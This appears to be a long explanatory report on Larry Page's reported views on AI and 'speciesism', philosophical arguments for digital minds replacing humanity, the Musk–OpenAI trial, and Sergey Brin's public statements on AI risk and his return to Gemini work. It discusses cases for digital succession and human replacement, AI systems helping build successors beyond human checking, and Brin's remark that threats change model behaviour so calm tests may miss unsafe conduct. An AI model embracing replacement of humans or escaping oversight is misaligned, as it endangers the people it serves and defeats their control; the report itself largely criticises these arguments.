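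Musk's motives can't explain everything, because he expressed his fears before he had most of those motives. Vance's 2015 biography described him as worrying that Page might naively be working on something that would end mankind. In February 2016, he told Brockman in a private email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won. Because the email was private and written years before the lawsuit, it is good evidence that he was really afraid of Google's AI.

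However, the email isn't evidence of what Page said. In it, Musk complained about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", which is a worry about who would hold power, but he didn't mention extinction or any remark by Page. Altman's email of May 2015 shows only that he wanted someone to get ahead of Google. In its own account of its founding, OpenAI also says that competing with DeepMind was part of the plan, but it doesn't mention Page's opinions. The reported trial evidence includes no message from Page and no second witness to the words about extinction.

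Neither Page nor Google is known to have publicly confirmed or denied the story. Page rarely speaks in public, so his silence is not an admission. Musk has described the argument in interviews, to a biographer and in court, while for Page's side readers have to rely on what Tegmark and other guests remember.

### How the trial ended

The court never had to decide what Page said or believed. He wasn't a party to the case, and Musk's testimony about him was meant to explain why Musk helped found OpenAI. Musk's lawyers also wanted to question an expert witness about the broader risk that AI might kill everyone, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, limited that testimony. She remarked that it was "ironic" for Musk to be building a company in the same field despite these risks.

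On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose.

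A ruling on that question probably wouldn't have settled what Page's views were either. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the jury and judge would have had to decide whether OpenAI's founders misused Musk's donations and broke their promises to him. They could have ruled either way without deciding whether Page called anyone a speciesist. The verdict doesn't show that they disbelieved Musk about Page, because the deadline for suing depended on when Musk learned of OpenAI's alleged wrongdoing.

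Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. An appeal would first have to deal with the deadline. Testimony from Page, or from another guest who heard the exchange about extinction, would do far more than an appeal to settle what Page said.

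## Is it speciesist to put human survival first?

Putting human survival first is speciesist only if the reason is that humans are human. Most people who want humanity to survive have other reasons too. The simplest is that nearly all of the roughly eight billion people alive want to keep living. The argument attributed to Page is therefore a poor defense of human extinction, although parts of it are hard to answer. Its merits don't depend on whether Page believes all of it.

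### From animals to digital minds

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, in a pamphlet against experiments on animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in his book *Animal Liberation* (1975). He defined it as a bias in favor of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. According to *Science and Speciesism*, Singer credited the word to Ryder and had invited him to co-write the book.

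*All Animals Are Equal* (Singer, 1974) begins with the Black liberation movement and the groups that followed its example, which Singer took as a model. He reasoned that if skin color is no excuse for ignoring someone's pain, neither is species. Singer was a utilitarian, meaning that he judged actions by their consequences for everyone affected. He took from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick the idea that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe".

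Singer and Helga Kuhse argued that killing a human is usually more serious than killing another animal because humans have greater mental powers, such as self-awareness and rationality. By the same reasoning, a digital mind whose powers exceed a person's might have a stronger claim to life than that person. One way to avoid this result is to say that moral status stops rising above some threshold, so that every being above it counts equally. Grau (2016) points out in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that the bioethicist Julian Savulescu instead treats moral status as a matter of degree and accepts that, on this view, smarter people have more of a right to live.

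Supporters of the idea of speciesism extend it from animals to digital minds. They argue that if a mind running on silicon chips could suffer or make plans, ignoring its interests because it runs on silicon would be the same mistake as ignoring a dog's interests because it is a dog. The evidence that dogs feel pain is much better, though. A dog has nerves and a brain much like a human's, which is good reason to think it feels pain. A program's descriptions of pain are weaker evidence, because a program trained on human writing can produce them fluently without feeling any pain.

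### The argument in steps

The argument attributed to Page has four steps:

1. How much a being matters morally depends on its mental capacities, such as feeling and self-awareness, and not on its species or material.
2. Digital minds could have these capacities as fully as humans do, or more fully.
3. So it is unjustified to prefer humans merely because they are human.
4. So a future in which digital minds replace humans need not be a loss.

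Step 3 follows from step 1 alone, and step 2 makes it relevant to AI. But step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 without several extra premises. The minds that actually replace humans must have the right capacities, not just some possible digital minds. Their lives must also go well. A civilization of conscious machines in permanent misery would matter a great deal morally, and it would be a catastrophe.

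The argument also works only if a new life can make up for a lost one. Some people think a farmer does no wrong by painlessly killing a hen and raising another that is just as happy, but very few accept the same reasoning about people.

Even with these premises, step 4 is a claim about how good the resulting world would be, and it doesn't follow that anyone may kill the people in this world to bring that one about. Equal moral status counts against doing so. If humans and digital minds matter equally, killing eight billion people is as bad as deleting eight billion digital minds. Similarly, a doctor who regards all patients as equals still may not kill one to free a bed for another.

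### The case for digital succession

Digital succession is the idea that digital minds may replace humans as the leading form of intelligence, and that this could be acceptable or good. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described future intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected humans to give way to them eventually, as parents do to grown children. On this view, the important part of what people pass on is their knowledge and culture, which machines could inherit as well as biological children can. The comparison makes the prospect less bleak but doesn't justify it, because children don't normally cause their parents' deaths.

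The philosopher John Danaher makes a gentler argument in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He claims that creating such beings could give people's own lives more meaning, partly because humanlike lives would continue after theirs had ended. This reason for creating digital minds applies just as well if humans survive alongside them.

Derek Shiller makes the most careful case for replacement itself in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and aging. He then asks what people alive now owe to future generations.

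Most people agree that it would be wrong to make future lives much worse for a small gain today, for example by heating the climate, but it is hard to explain why. A large policy change affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer from a hotter climate would never have existed without the policy that caused it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. If the policy is wrong anyway, the reason must be that it leads to worse lives when better ones were possible, even if different people would have lived them.

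Shiller argues that the same reasoning favors much better lives over decent ones when people today would lose comparatively little. Well-designed artificial beings could have much better lives than humans while using less land and food. He concludes that once such beings are possible, people should let humanity die out and leave its resources to them.

He rules out force and suicide. He imagines each generation having fewer children until humanity ends, with artificial companions to keep the last humans from being lonely. He calls this "the good and decent thing" to do but doesn't say it is a duty, and he allows that people may still have a right to have human children.

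Shiller considers whether people could improve themselves instead. He thinks that starting again would be easier than repairing bodies that didn't evolve to be easily fixed, and that even perfect humans would still need food. He also responds to those who would preserve humans for the sake of diversity, as they would pandas, by arguing that designed minds could vary far more than people do. He adds that a few small human communities could remain. This is a larger concession than he suggests, because humanity would then not be extinct.

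The weakest part of Shiller's argument is probably the step from a duty to avoid harm to a duty to provide benefits. Many people think they must not ruin the future but have no duty to make it as good as possible. Shiller answers that this distinction is hard to draw when today's choices decide who will exist. He is right, but people draw plenty of moral distinctions they can't define precisely. He may also underestimate the sacrifice, which would be great for anyone who badly wants human grandchildren.

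He defends beings that people have designed to live well and introduced without force. An AI that escaped control and killed everyone would meet neither condition, so his argument does not support it. Yet Musk says he was asking Page about AI wiping out all humans.

Richard Sutton makes a different argument about succession. He won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable. He said that nobody governs the whole world and that people don't agree on how it should be run. He expects researchers to eventually work out how intelligence works and continue past the human level, and he expects the most intelligent beings to gain resources and power over time. He counts humans who have enhanced themselves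 with AI among the possible successors.

These predictions could all come true without making succession good, and Sutton said that some of the outcomes could be bad. They also don't imply extinction. Chimpanzees have lost nearly all control over their future and still exist, but their survival now depends on what humans decide, and people in the same position would take little comfort in still existing.

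Sutton explained why he welcomes succession with a phrase close to Sidgwick's, asking Patel to set aside the human perspective and "take the point of view of the universe". From that view, he said, people are starting one of the universe's four great stages. He argued that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas AIs will be able to design other AIs. In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles (Sutton, 2026), he again called AI the inevitable next step in the universe's development and said people should embrace it with courage and pride.

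Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of them. Sutton said that people who think the world is in a bad state, as he does, are more open to change. Patel said a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer. By the end, Sutton agreed that any change should be voluntary.

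Sutton is more persuasive about how to treat AIs than about letting them succeed humans. At a Toronto conference in 2023, Sutton, then a DeepMind research scientist, said that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he suggested treating some AIs, though not self-driving cars, more like citizens than tools. A person can agree with all of this and still reject succession, because citizens don't normally replace one another.

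### Loyalty to one's own species

In *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published after his death, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. They are important "to us", and he thought this was enough. People send help to someone trapped in a burning building without first asking how self-aware the victim is.

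Williams then questioned the capacities, such as self-awareness, that his opponents put in place of species. If self-awareness matters because people value it, people value human beings too. If it matters because the universe is simply better for containing it, his opponents are relying on the cosmic viewpoint he had rejected. Sutton's argument from the universe is open to the same objection.

A racist could also say that white people matter more "to us". Williams thought the two cases differed because racists who had to justify themselves invented facts about other people's intelligence, while people who favor humans don't usually offer any further reason. Savulescu replied that this is an accident of history, since a racist could drop the invented facts and appeal to race alone. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* raise the further problem of how to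 tell acceptable group loyalties from unacceptable ones. They also point out that someone can deny that humans matter more from a human point of view.

These are good objections. Williams showed that people can favor humans without believing that humans have cosmic importance, but he didn't show that they are right to do so.

In Williams's best-known example, aliens who are wiser and kinder than people conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. He thought that someone who considers loyalty to humanity a mere prejudice might end up agreeing with them. If that person felt reluctant to agree, he argued, they couldn't be sure the reluctance wasn't another prejudice. He finished by asking, "Which side are you on?"

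Grau quotes Singer as answering that he was on "the side that does what is right". But Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could ever find that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. So the most famous critic of speciesism accepted human extinction only as a hypothetical last resort, and he didn't say that the aliens' intelligence gave them a right to the planet.

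Savulescu suggested that people could resist out of self-interest, and Grau complained that this avoids the moral question. Both men could give the better answer that people may defend themselves against anyone who tries to kill them without good cause, and that conscious digital minds would have the same right. Someone who believes this can resist the aliens without special loyalty to humans.

Savulescu also imagined people discovering that half of their neighbors were built from silicon. He expected that few would mind, and concluded that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that people would still count those neighbors as human in the everyday sense, which has little to do with genes. This answers the objection to Williams, but it makes his argument less useful to anyone who wants to exclude digital minds permanently. If silicon neighbors can belong to humanity because of how they live,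 some AIs might eventually belong too.

### Successors that feel nothing

Digital successors might have no experiences. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy them, like a Disneyland without children. If consciousness is what gives a life value, replacing humans with such machines would destroy everything of value on Earth, apart from any other animals that survived. Someone who objects on these grounds isn't being speciesist, because they can accept that capacities matter more than material and still doubt that the machines would have the right ones.

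Shiller has a partial answer. He argues that if engineers copied what neurons do, the resulting beings would behave like people. When similar behavior comes from similar processes, it is reasonable to infer similar experience, as people already do with animals. He admits this is debatable. But his argument works best for machines that closely copy a brain, and today's language models work quite differently.

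A defender of succession could accept that the successors might not be conscious and still favor replacing humans. Suppose the probability that the successors are conscious is *p*, and that if they are, their world would be *V* times as good as a human one. If a world without consciousness is worth nothing, replacement has an expected value of *pV*, compared with 1 for keeping humans. Replacement therefore has the higher expected value whenever *V* is greater than 1/*p*. With a 10% chance of consciousness, the successors' world would have to be more than ten times as good, which someone who shares Shiller's hopes might well expect.

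But this calculation treats killing people as only a loss of well-being. It also assumes the choice must be made now. Waiting would delay a better world by some years, whereas a mistake would be permanent. A defender could object that nobody may ever find out whether machines are conscious, so the wait might never end. Even then, people could create digital minds without replacing humans.

Page reportedly called machine consciousness a red herring. But consciousness is irrelevant to the speciesism argument only if something else, such as intelligence or having goals, gives a being moral weight. That view is possible, but it implies that a chess program might deserve a little moral concern.

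### The people already alive

Shiller and Sutton both want succession to be voluntary. If it were, extinction would be very unlikely, because humanity could survive even if only a few thousand people kept having children. A movement that kept its promise not to use force would almost certainly end in coexistence, perhaps with far fewer humans. An AI company or its founders couldn't consent for everyone else.

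Sutton told Patel that most people have never had much say over atom bombs or governments. This is true, but having had little say in the past isn't consent. He also said it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way one wants. That criticism applies at least as well to someone who builds humanity's successor as to the people who object to it.

The claims of people alive today give little reason to regret it if humanity dwindled away by free choice over many centuries. Someone who thinks this would still be a terrible loss needs another reason, such as the value of human culture or the loyalty that Williams defended. If their only reason is that the successors wouldn't be human, the charge of speciesism has some force.

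### Concern, indifference and confidence

Concern for digital minds, indifference to human extinction and confidence that AI will be benign do not imply one another, though people often treat them as one attitude. Someone concerned for digital minds thinks that AI systems might have interests that count, which is compatible with strict safety rules. This concern can even be a reason to slow down, because a company that built conscious minds in a hurry might build miserable ones.

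Musk attributes to Page the view that human extinction wouldn't matter so long as some intelligence survived. Shiller doesn't hold this view, since he wants humans replaced only by beings with much better lives, and without force. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some "AI successionists" explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but are open to humanity's replacement.

People who are confident that AI will be benign are making a forecast, and many of them care a lot about human survival. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments that speakers have made about AI risk. Five speakers argued that superintelligent AI would protect humanity from threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which suggests that they think human survival matters.

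Sutton has sometimes sounded just as confident. The National University of Singapore's NUS News reported that he expected superintelligent AI to be an "unalloyed good" for the world, which is hard to reconcile with the bad outcomes he mentioned to Patel. At the Toronto conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, said history has "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Williams, however, thought humans had probably helped drive other humanlike species to extinction.

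Tegmark's "digital utopians" believe that digital life is desirable and confidently predict that it will turn out well. They need not be indifferent to human extinction, and one who came to expect a massacre could be as horrified as anyone else.

Musk cheerfully accepted the label "speciesist", but he didn't have to concede that. He could have granted digital minds the same moral status as people and still asked what would stop them from killing everyone.

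## What has Sergey Brin said about the dangers of AI?

Sergey Brin has named more dangers of AI in public than Larry Page. In a signed 2018 letter to shareholders, he asked how AI would affect jobs, whether anyone could understand how it worked, and whether it might be unfair, manipulative or unsafe. But in his main public statements up to June 2026, he has not discussed human extinction or people losing control of AI in any depth. Since returning to work on Gemini, he has talked much more about how soon AGI will arrive than about what could go wrong.

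### Early doubts

When Vinod Khosla asked in July 2014 how far AI had come, Brin joked that Page was Google's latest model and "not perfect yet". He then said that Google Brain's software was already helping the company's self-driving cars, and that he hoped DeepMind would one day produce "fully reasoning AI". According to the Khosla Ventures transcript, he said it would be foolish to make predictions because computer scientists had promised this for decades and "not at all delivered". But he was sure it was possible, because human beings prove that intelligent things can exist. He said people should presume that machines would someday "reason, think and do things better than we can".

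That is close to a prediction of superintelligence, and he gave no warning about it. The only risk of AI he discussed that day was unemployment, which worried him less than it worried Page. He expected machines to keep replacing human tasks, as they had for a century, but thought the work would shift to other areas because people always want more goods, entertainment or creativity.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2017, Brin admitted that he had not foreseen the rise of deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data and which underlies most of today's AI. "I didn't pay attention to it at all," he said, as Chainey (2017) reports in *Google co-founder Sergey Brin*. When he trained as a computer scientist in the 1990s, everybody believed that neural networks didn't work.

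Brin had been unusually well placed to notice, since Google Brain was one of the projects he oversaw as head of Google X, the company's division for ambitious long shots. In *An Insight, An Idea with Sergey Brin*, Kuo (2017) writes that Jeff Dean, one of the project's leaders, told Brin in 2011 that the computer had made a picture of a cat. Brin brushed him off. By 2017, Google Brain's work was part of nearly every main Google product.

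Brin concluded that nobody could forecast AI accurately. "We don't really know the limits," he said, and he told the audience to doubt his answers. He also said he felt like "the Luddite in the room", which sounds fearful when quoted alone. Chainey took him to mean that other people's ambitions for AI shocked him, while Kuo treated the remark as a joke about how much attention AI was getting at Davos.

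He again discussed the risk to jobs. He hoped people freed from mundane tasks would find more creative ones, and wanted to preserve the meaning that many get from their work. When someone asked whether such rapid change called for a new kind of governance, he said he was "blown away" by how enlightened the conversations at Davos were. Kuo doesn't mention any rule that Brin wanted.

### The 2018 founders' letter

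Brin's fullest statement on risk is Alphabet's *2017 Founders' Letter*, published in April 2018, which he signed as the company's president. He called the revival of AI the most significant development in computing in his lifetime and listed eleven uses for it, from translating languages to finding planets. He then said that such powerful tools bring new questions and responsibilities, and asked five questions.

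The first was how AI would affect employment. The second was how people could understand what these systems "are doing under the hood". This is difficult because a neural network learns its own way of doing a task, and its makers may not know why it reached a decision or when it will fail. Brin also asked about measures of fairness (the problem of bias) and how AI might manipulate people. He didn't say whether he meant people using AI to manipulate others or AI systems doing it unprompted. His last question was "Are they safe?"

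He wrote that serious research was under way on all these issues, and mentioned some of Alphabet's "noteworthy initiatives on AI safety". Safety was the only one of the five that he explained further, in a single sentence saying that it covered everything from "fears of sci-fi style sentience" to near-term questions such as checking how well self-driving cars perform. The cars were a practical concern for Alphabet because its subsidiary Waymo had begun running fully self-driving cars on public roads.

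The phrase about sentience is the closest the letter comes to existential risk, and it describes the problem badly. Sentience is the capacity to feel, but a system that feels nothing could still pursue a goal in ways that harm people, who might be unable to stop it. Calling the fear "sci-fi" makes it sound less serious, although Brin did include it among the concerns researchers were studying. He didn't mention extinction, loss of control, weapons or criminals' use of AI.

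One of the eleven uses Brin listed, AutoML, looks more important now than it did then. AutoML was Google software that helped to create better neural networks. Brin presented AI that improves AI as another benefit, and none of his five questions was specifically about it.

Some of the press coverage made the letter sound more alarming than it was. Cuthbertson (2018), in *Google founder warns of AI’s ‘sci-fi style sentience’ potential*, reported Brin as saying that AI's evolution "could lead to doomsday scenarios seen in science fiction", but Brin had written nothing of the kind. The Register's *Google founder Sergey Brin promises to protect humanity from AI* (2018) was sarcastic, but Brin hadn't made the promise in its headline either. He had said that he expected Alphabet to lead in the ethics of AI as well as the technology, and that its goal was to proceed with "deep responsibility, care,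 and humility". The headline of 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin in Alphabet Founders’ Letter notes AI ‘technology renaissance’* (2018) was more accurate, mentioning a "need for caution".

The letter is good evidence of which risks Alphabet was willing to acknowledge in public, but weaker evidence of what Brin himself worried about, because a president writing to shareholders has to sound responsible.

### Project Maven

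A month later, Brin defended a use of AI that the letter had left out. Google had won a contract to work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyze drone footage, and some employees had resigned over it. Fortune (2018), citing the *New York Times*, reported that Brin had explained the decision to staff, saying it would be better for the world if military groups worked with Google as well as with traditional defense contractors. This is a secondhand summary, so its exact wording deserves little weight.

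The risk at issue was the harm that armed forces might do by misusing AI. Brin seems to have argued that the military would get the technology from somebody and that Google would be a better supplier than most. Fortune's writer, Aaron Pressman, called this a rationalization that "could justify almost any unethical or risky decision". He had a point, because anyone who trusts their own intentions can make the same argument. Sam Altman made a similar case in 2015 for building advanced AI before Google did.

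The argument can still be right in a particular case, but only if the work would go ahead without Google and Google would insist on limits that other suppliers wouldn't. The first condition was plausible, since Google said that Amazon and Microsoft were also competing for the work. As for the second, Google said it was drawing up guidelines that would ban AI work on weapons, but Brin's reported remark doesn't include any limits.

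Brin was president of Alphabet, but the employees who opposed Google's Pentagon contract succeeded. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, reported on 1 June that Google would let the contract lapse the following year. In 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Google had agreed to let the American military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", even though close to 600 employees had signed an open letter opposing the deal. Brin's defence of military work in 2018 doesn't show that he had any part in the new agreement.

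### The May 2025 interviews

By May 2025 Brin was working on Gemini and had become willing to make forecasts. On 20 May he made a surprise appearance at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, during the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's interview with Demis Hassabis. Brin and Hassabis both said that AGI would probably arrive around 2030, according to Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025). VentureBeat quoted Brin as saying, "We fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI." Kantrowitz (2025) quoted him in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* as saying that no computer scientist should be retired at a time like this.

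Wanting to be first can affect risk, even though it isn't an opinion about risk. A company racing its rivals has a reason to cut its safety tests short. But someone who thinks Google is more careful than its rivals could argue that the world would be safer if Google won, and Brin reportedly made much the same argument about Maven.

VentureBeat described a tension between Brin, who wanted to be first, and Hassabis, who was warning of overreach. In the passage it quoted, though, Hassabis was complaining about hype, not discussing whether AGI would be dangerous. He said existing systems weren't consistent enough to count as fully general.

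Brin was less guarded with the hosts of *All-In*, a podcast about business and technology, at an event in Miami. The Singju Post (2025), which published a transcript, dates the interview to 20 May, but that is probably when the recording came out, since Brin was on stage in California that day.

One of the hosts said that he got "sassy" with Gemini. Brin replied that AI models in general "tend to do better if you threaten them", for instance with physical violence or kidnapping. He added that people felt weird about this, "so we don't really talk about that". He cited no experiment, and he was at least half joking. He was talking about getting better answers, so the remark is poor evidence of his views on risk. If models could feel fear, threatening them would raise a moral question, but Brin didn't say whether he thought they could. The remark also suggests a problem for safety testing.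 If a threat can change how a model behaves, good behavior in a calm test may not be enough to show that it is safe.

A host later raised digital succession almost directly, asking whether Brin agreed with an old comment by Page that humans were "a stepping stone in evolution". Brin began by saying that "sometimes us nerdy guys go and have a little too much wine". He then said that AI was already better than he was at some math and coding, and that this "doesn't really bother me" because he used it as a tool. He acknowledged that he might feel differently if it became more capable.

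Brin's answer was about how it feels to be outperformed. He didn't say whether machines would replace people or whether it would matter if they did, and he neither confirmed nor denied that Page had made the comment. His joke about wine fits Tegmark's memory of a long argument that began after cocktails, and may mean that Brin had heard such talk himself. But he might equally have been joking to get past an awkward question about a friend, so the joke adds very little to the evidence about Page.

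### Questions at AGI House

On 3 June 2026 Brin took questions for nearly half an hour at AGI House, a mansion near San Francisco that hosts events for people starting AI companies. CEOInterviews.AI's *Sergey Brin* (2026) lists a dozen questions from the session, none about safety.

When someone asked Brin what his next big bet would be after AGI, he said that everybody was focused on "accelerating the growth in AI right now", and that anyone who knew what came next would have a fantastic company. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It* based its headline on this admission. The question was about new infrastructure and products, so a business answer was natural, but someone preoccupied with existential risk would probably have said more about life after AGI.

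Another questioner suggested that superintelligence meant being able to solve NP-complete problems. Nobody knows a fast method that always gives the best answer to these problems, which include finding the shortest route through a long list of cities. Brin disagreed, saying that superintelligence meant being smarter than humans. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, he said, and in that case even a very smart AI couldn't find one. He was right that a superintelligence could not do everything, but this is little comfort about safety, because humans dominate every other species even though they can't reliably solve these problems either.

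Brin's most useful remark for thinking about safety came in an answer about how to write prompts. He said that even the people who build Gemini "don't know exactly where the edges are". His example was the discovery, some years earlier, that models did much better when told to think step by step, which had seemed "like the dumbest thing ever". The same uncertainty makes it hard to test a model for dangerous abilities, because testers can miss an ability that a simple change of wording would bring out. Brin had said in Davos that nobody knew AI's limits, and he told the *All-In* hosts much the same, but he hasn't presented this as a danger.

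*谢尔盖·布林现身"开放麦* (Yara, 2026) is a Chinese account of the session that includes Brin's later answers. Brin said the Gemini team had become quite inward-looking and now spent most of its time using its tools to build better tools. He wanted to know whether AI could monitor the training of new models and generate the data for that training. He tended to think of AGI as AI that can improve itself, though he conceded that the other common definition, AI that can do anything a person can, might be more correct.

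He was describing an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next round. People who fear losing control of AI worry about this process because each new system might be harder for humans to check than the last. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the work on Gemini and spends a lot of time with Brin, has cited a similar worry as a reason for humans to keep overseeing the process. In Yara's account, Brin doesn't mention the danger.

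Someone also asked what only humans would be able to do once superintelligence arrived. Brin pointed out that people kept playing chess after a computer beat Garry Kasparov, and that human Go players became stronger after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best of them. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that life would lose its meaning. It is less helpful on unemployment, since very few people make a living from chess, and it doesn't address loss of control, because a chess program has no power over anything except the game.

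### Whether his views have changed

In 2014 Brin thought it foolish to predict the arrival of reasoning machines, and in 2017 he thought it impossible to forecast AI accurately, but by 2025 he expected AGI in about five years. If he is right, the dangers he raised in 2018 have become more urgent. He now says less about most of them.

He still talks about work. On *All-In* he said he didn't know how to think about his children's education, given that AI was already ahead of them in subjects such as math. He thought they should do what they liked and hoped it would be challenging. Fairness came up only incidentally, when Brin told the hosts he had asked an AI tool to read a Gemini team's work chat and identify who deserved a promotion. It picked a quiet young engineer he had never noticed. He checked the choice with her manager, who agreed, and he thought she had been promoted. The tool may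 have corrected a human oversight, but Brin didn't mention that such a tool could also be biased, which was one of his worries in the letter.

He had also used the tool to assign work to the team, pasting its messages into the chat without at first saying that an AI had written them. He soon confessed, and it seems to have done no harm. This was a trivial case of AI misleading people, but he told the story as an example of how well AI can manage a team. He does not discuss terrorism, military use, extinction or loss of control in either the *All-In* transcript or the accounts of the AGI House session.

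The evidence that Brin stopped caring about safety after 2018 is thin, because his letter that year is the exception in his record. When he spoke without a script in 2014 and 2017, he mostly discussed what AI could do and what would happen to jobs, as he does now. He was Alphabet's president when he wrote the letter, but he now has no executive title and often speaks to admirers who want to hear about products. His complaint to staff in February 2025 about "nanny products" doesn't settle whether his views changed, because it was about products that are too cautious.

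Like Page, Brin has said more about jobs than about any other danger of AI, but he has spoken about the dangers more fully and much more recently. The views on digital succession that Musk and Tegmark attribute to Page are not evidence of what Brin thinks. Brin calls AI a tool, and at AGI House he said he probably wouldn't change his own biology for today's models, whereas Page reportedly expected humans to merge with machines. But Brin hasn't publicly rejected Page's reported views, so it would be just as wrong to treat him as an opponent of them. When the two spoke with Khosla in 2014, Page denied that they had ever fundamentally disagreed, and Brin contradicted him, saying "We really disagree." Moments later, Brin said they had come to "think remarkably alike".

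## How did Brin come back to AI work between 2022 and 2024?

Sergey Brin started going back to Google's offices because he was unhappy in retirement, and he began working seriously on AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the summer of 2023 he was spending three or four days a week with the researchers building Gemini. He has since blamed Google's slow start on too little investment and a fear of releasing chatbots that say foolish things. His explanation fits the years before ChatGPT well, but it fits Google's embarrassing AI mistakes of February 2023 and February 2024 much less well.

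### From retirement to "code red"

In December 2025 Brin told a Stanford student that retiring had been "the worst decision" (transcript of Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). He had imagined sitting in cafés and studying physics, but the pandemic closed the cafés, and he felt himself "spiraling" and losing his sharpness. When Google let some staff back into its offices, he began to join them occasionally, and he gradually spent more of his time on the project later named Gemini.

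Brin's return was less direct than the story suggests. In January 2023, a *New York Times* article reprinted by Deccan Herald reported that since 2019 the founders had mostly visited Alphabet to check on its "moonshot" projects. Brin was also occupied with airships and disaster relief. In March 2024, he said he had come back because AI had become too exciting to miss. He probably wanted to work again because he was bored, and chose AI because of its progress.

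ChatGPT alarmed Google because it could explain things in plain language and might therefore replace search engines for many questions. Pichai declared a "code red", which upended existing plans and sped up work on AI. In December 2022 he invited Page and Brin to several meetings with executives. Two unnamed people told the *Times* that the founders reviewed Google's strategy for AI products, approved plans, and pitched ideas for adding chatbot features to search. Pichai didn't formally need their approval, but their voting power gave him good reason to want it.

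Brin's next reported step came on 24 January 2023, when he asked for access to the data used to train LaMDA, the chatbot that Google had announced in 2021 but hadn't released widely. *Forbes* saw screenshots of the request, which seemed to be his first of this kind in years. According to the *Forbes* report quoted in Slashdot's *Back At Google Again, Cofounder Sergey Brin Just Filed His First Code*, he changed two lines of a settings file to add his username. Several dozen engineers approved the change, some apparently just so they could say they had reviewed the co-founder's code.

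Not every reaction was positive. Business Insider quotes one employee's comment, "Fix Google First", and suggests it referred to the 12,000 job cuts Google had announced four days earlier.

### At work on Gemini

The fullest account of what Brin did next is *Sergey Brin Is Back in the Trenches at Google*, a July 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article by Kruppa and Seetharaman based on interviews with unnamed current and former employees. Brin sat with AI researchers in a new building in Mountain View, California, where Pichai also had an office. He discussed technical matters such as loss curves, which show how a model's errors fall as it trains. He also held weekly discussions of new research and intervened in the hiring of sought-after researchers.

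Google said that Brin had no formal new role, but some researchers welcomed him because they took his presence as an endorsement of their work. Hassabis, the head of the newly merged Google DeepMind, worked from London along with many of his executives, so researchers in California may have been especially glad to have a founder nearby. Brin was now in the building most days, although he and Page had promised Pichai "advice and love, but not daily nagging" when they stepped back in 2019. A person familiar with Pichai's thinking told the *Journal* that Pichai encouraged Brin's contributions.

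Employees also told the *Journal* that Brin had needed to catch up on recent developments and hadn't contributed much code. That is hard to reconcile with the Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023), the technical paper on the first Gemini models, which credits him as a "core contributor". The paper defines a core contributor as someone who "had significant impact throughout the project", and it has a lower category for people who were only partially involved.

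Brin could have had that impact through hiring and technical advice without writing much code. The credit is weak evidence of how much he did, because he shares it with hundreds of others, in random order, and the people compiling the list would have found it awkward to leave out a founder who came in most days. In February 2026, Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming", so he may have written more code later.

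Page did much less, as far as is publicly known. He attended the December 2022 meetings, and he and Brin sat in on reviews of AI products planned for Google's May 2023 developer conference. The *Journal* doesn't describe him working with the Gemini researchers, and he isn't listed as a contributor to the Gemini paper. Hassabis told *Fortune* that Page was getting involved in "more strategic ways", but he didn't explain in the published remark what that meant or when it began.

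Page was absent from the laboratory, but he may still have been interested in the products. Vic Gundotra, a former Google executive, told the *Times* that when he showed Page a new Gmail feature around 2008, Page was unimpressed and asked why it couldn't write the email automatically.

### Rehiring Noam Shazeer

Brin's interest in hiring reportedly led to Noam Shazeer's return to Google, one of the most expensive hires in the industry's history. Shazeer co-wrote Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Gemini and nearly every other large language model. He left in 2021, after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

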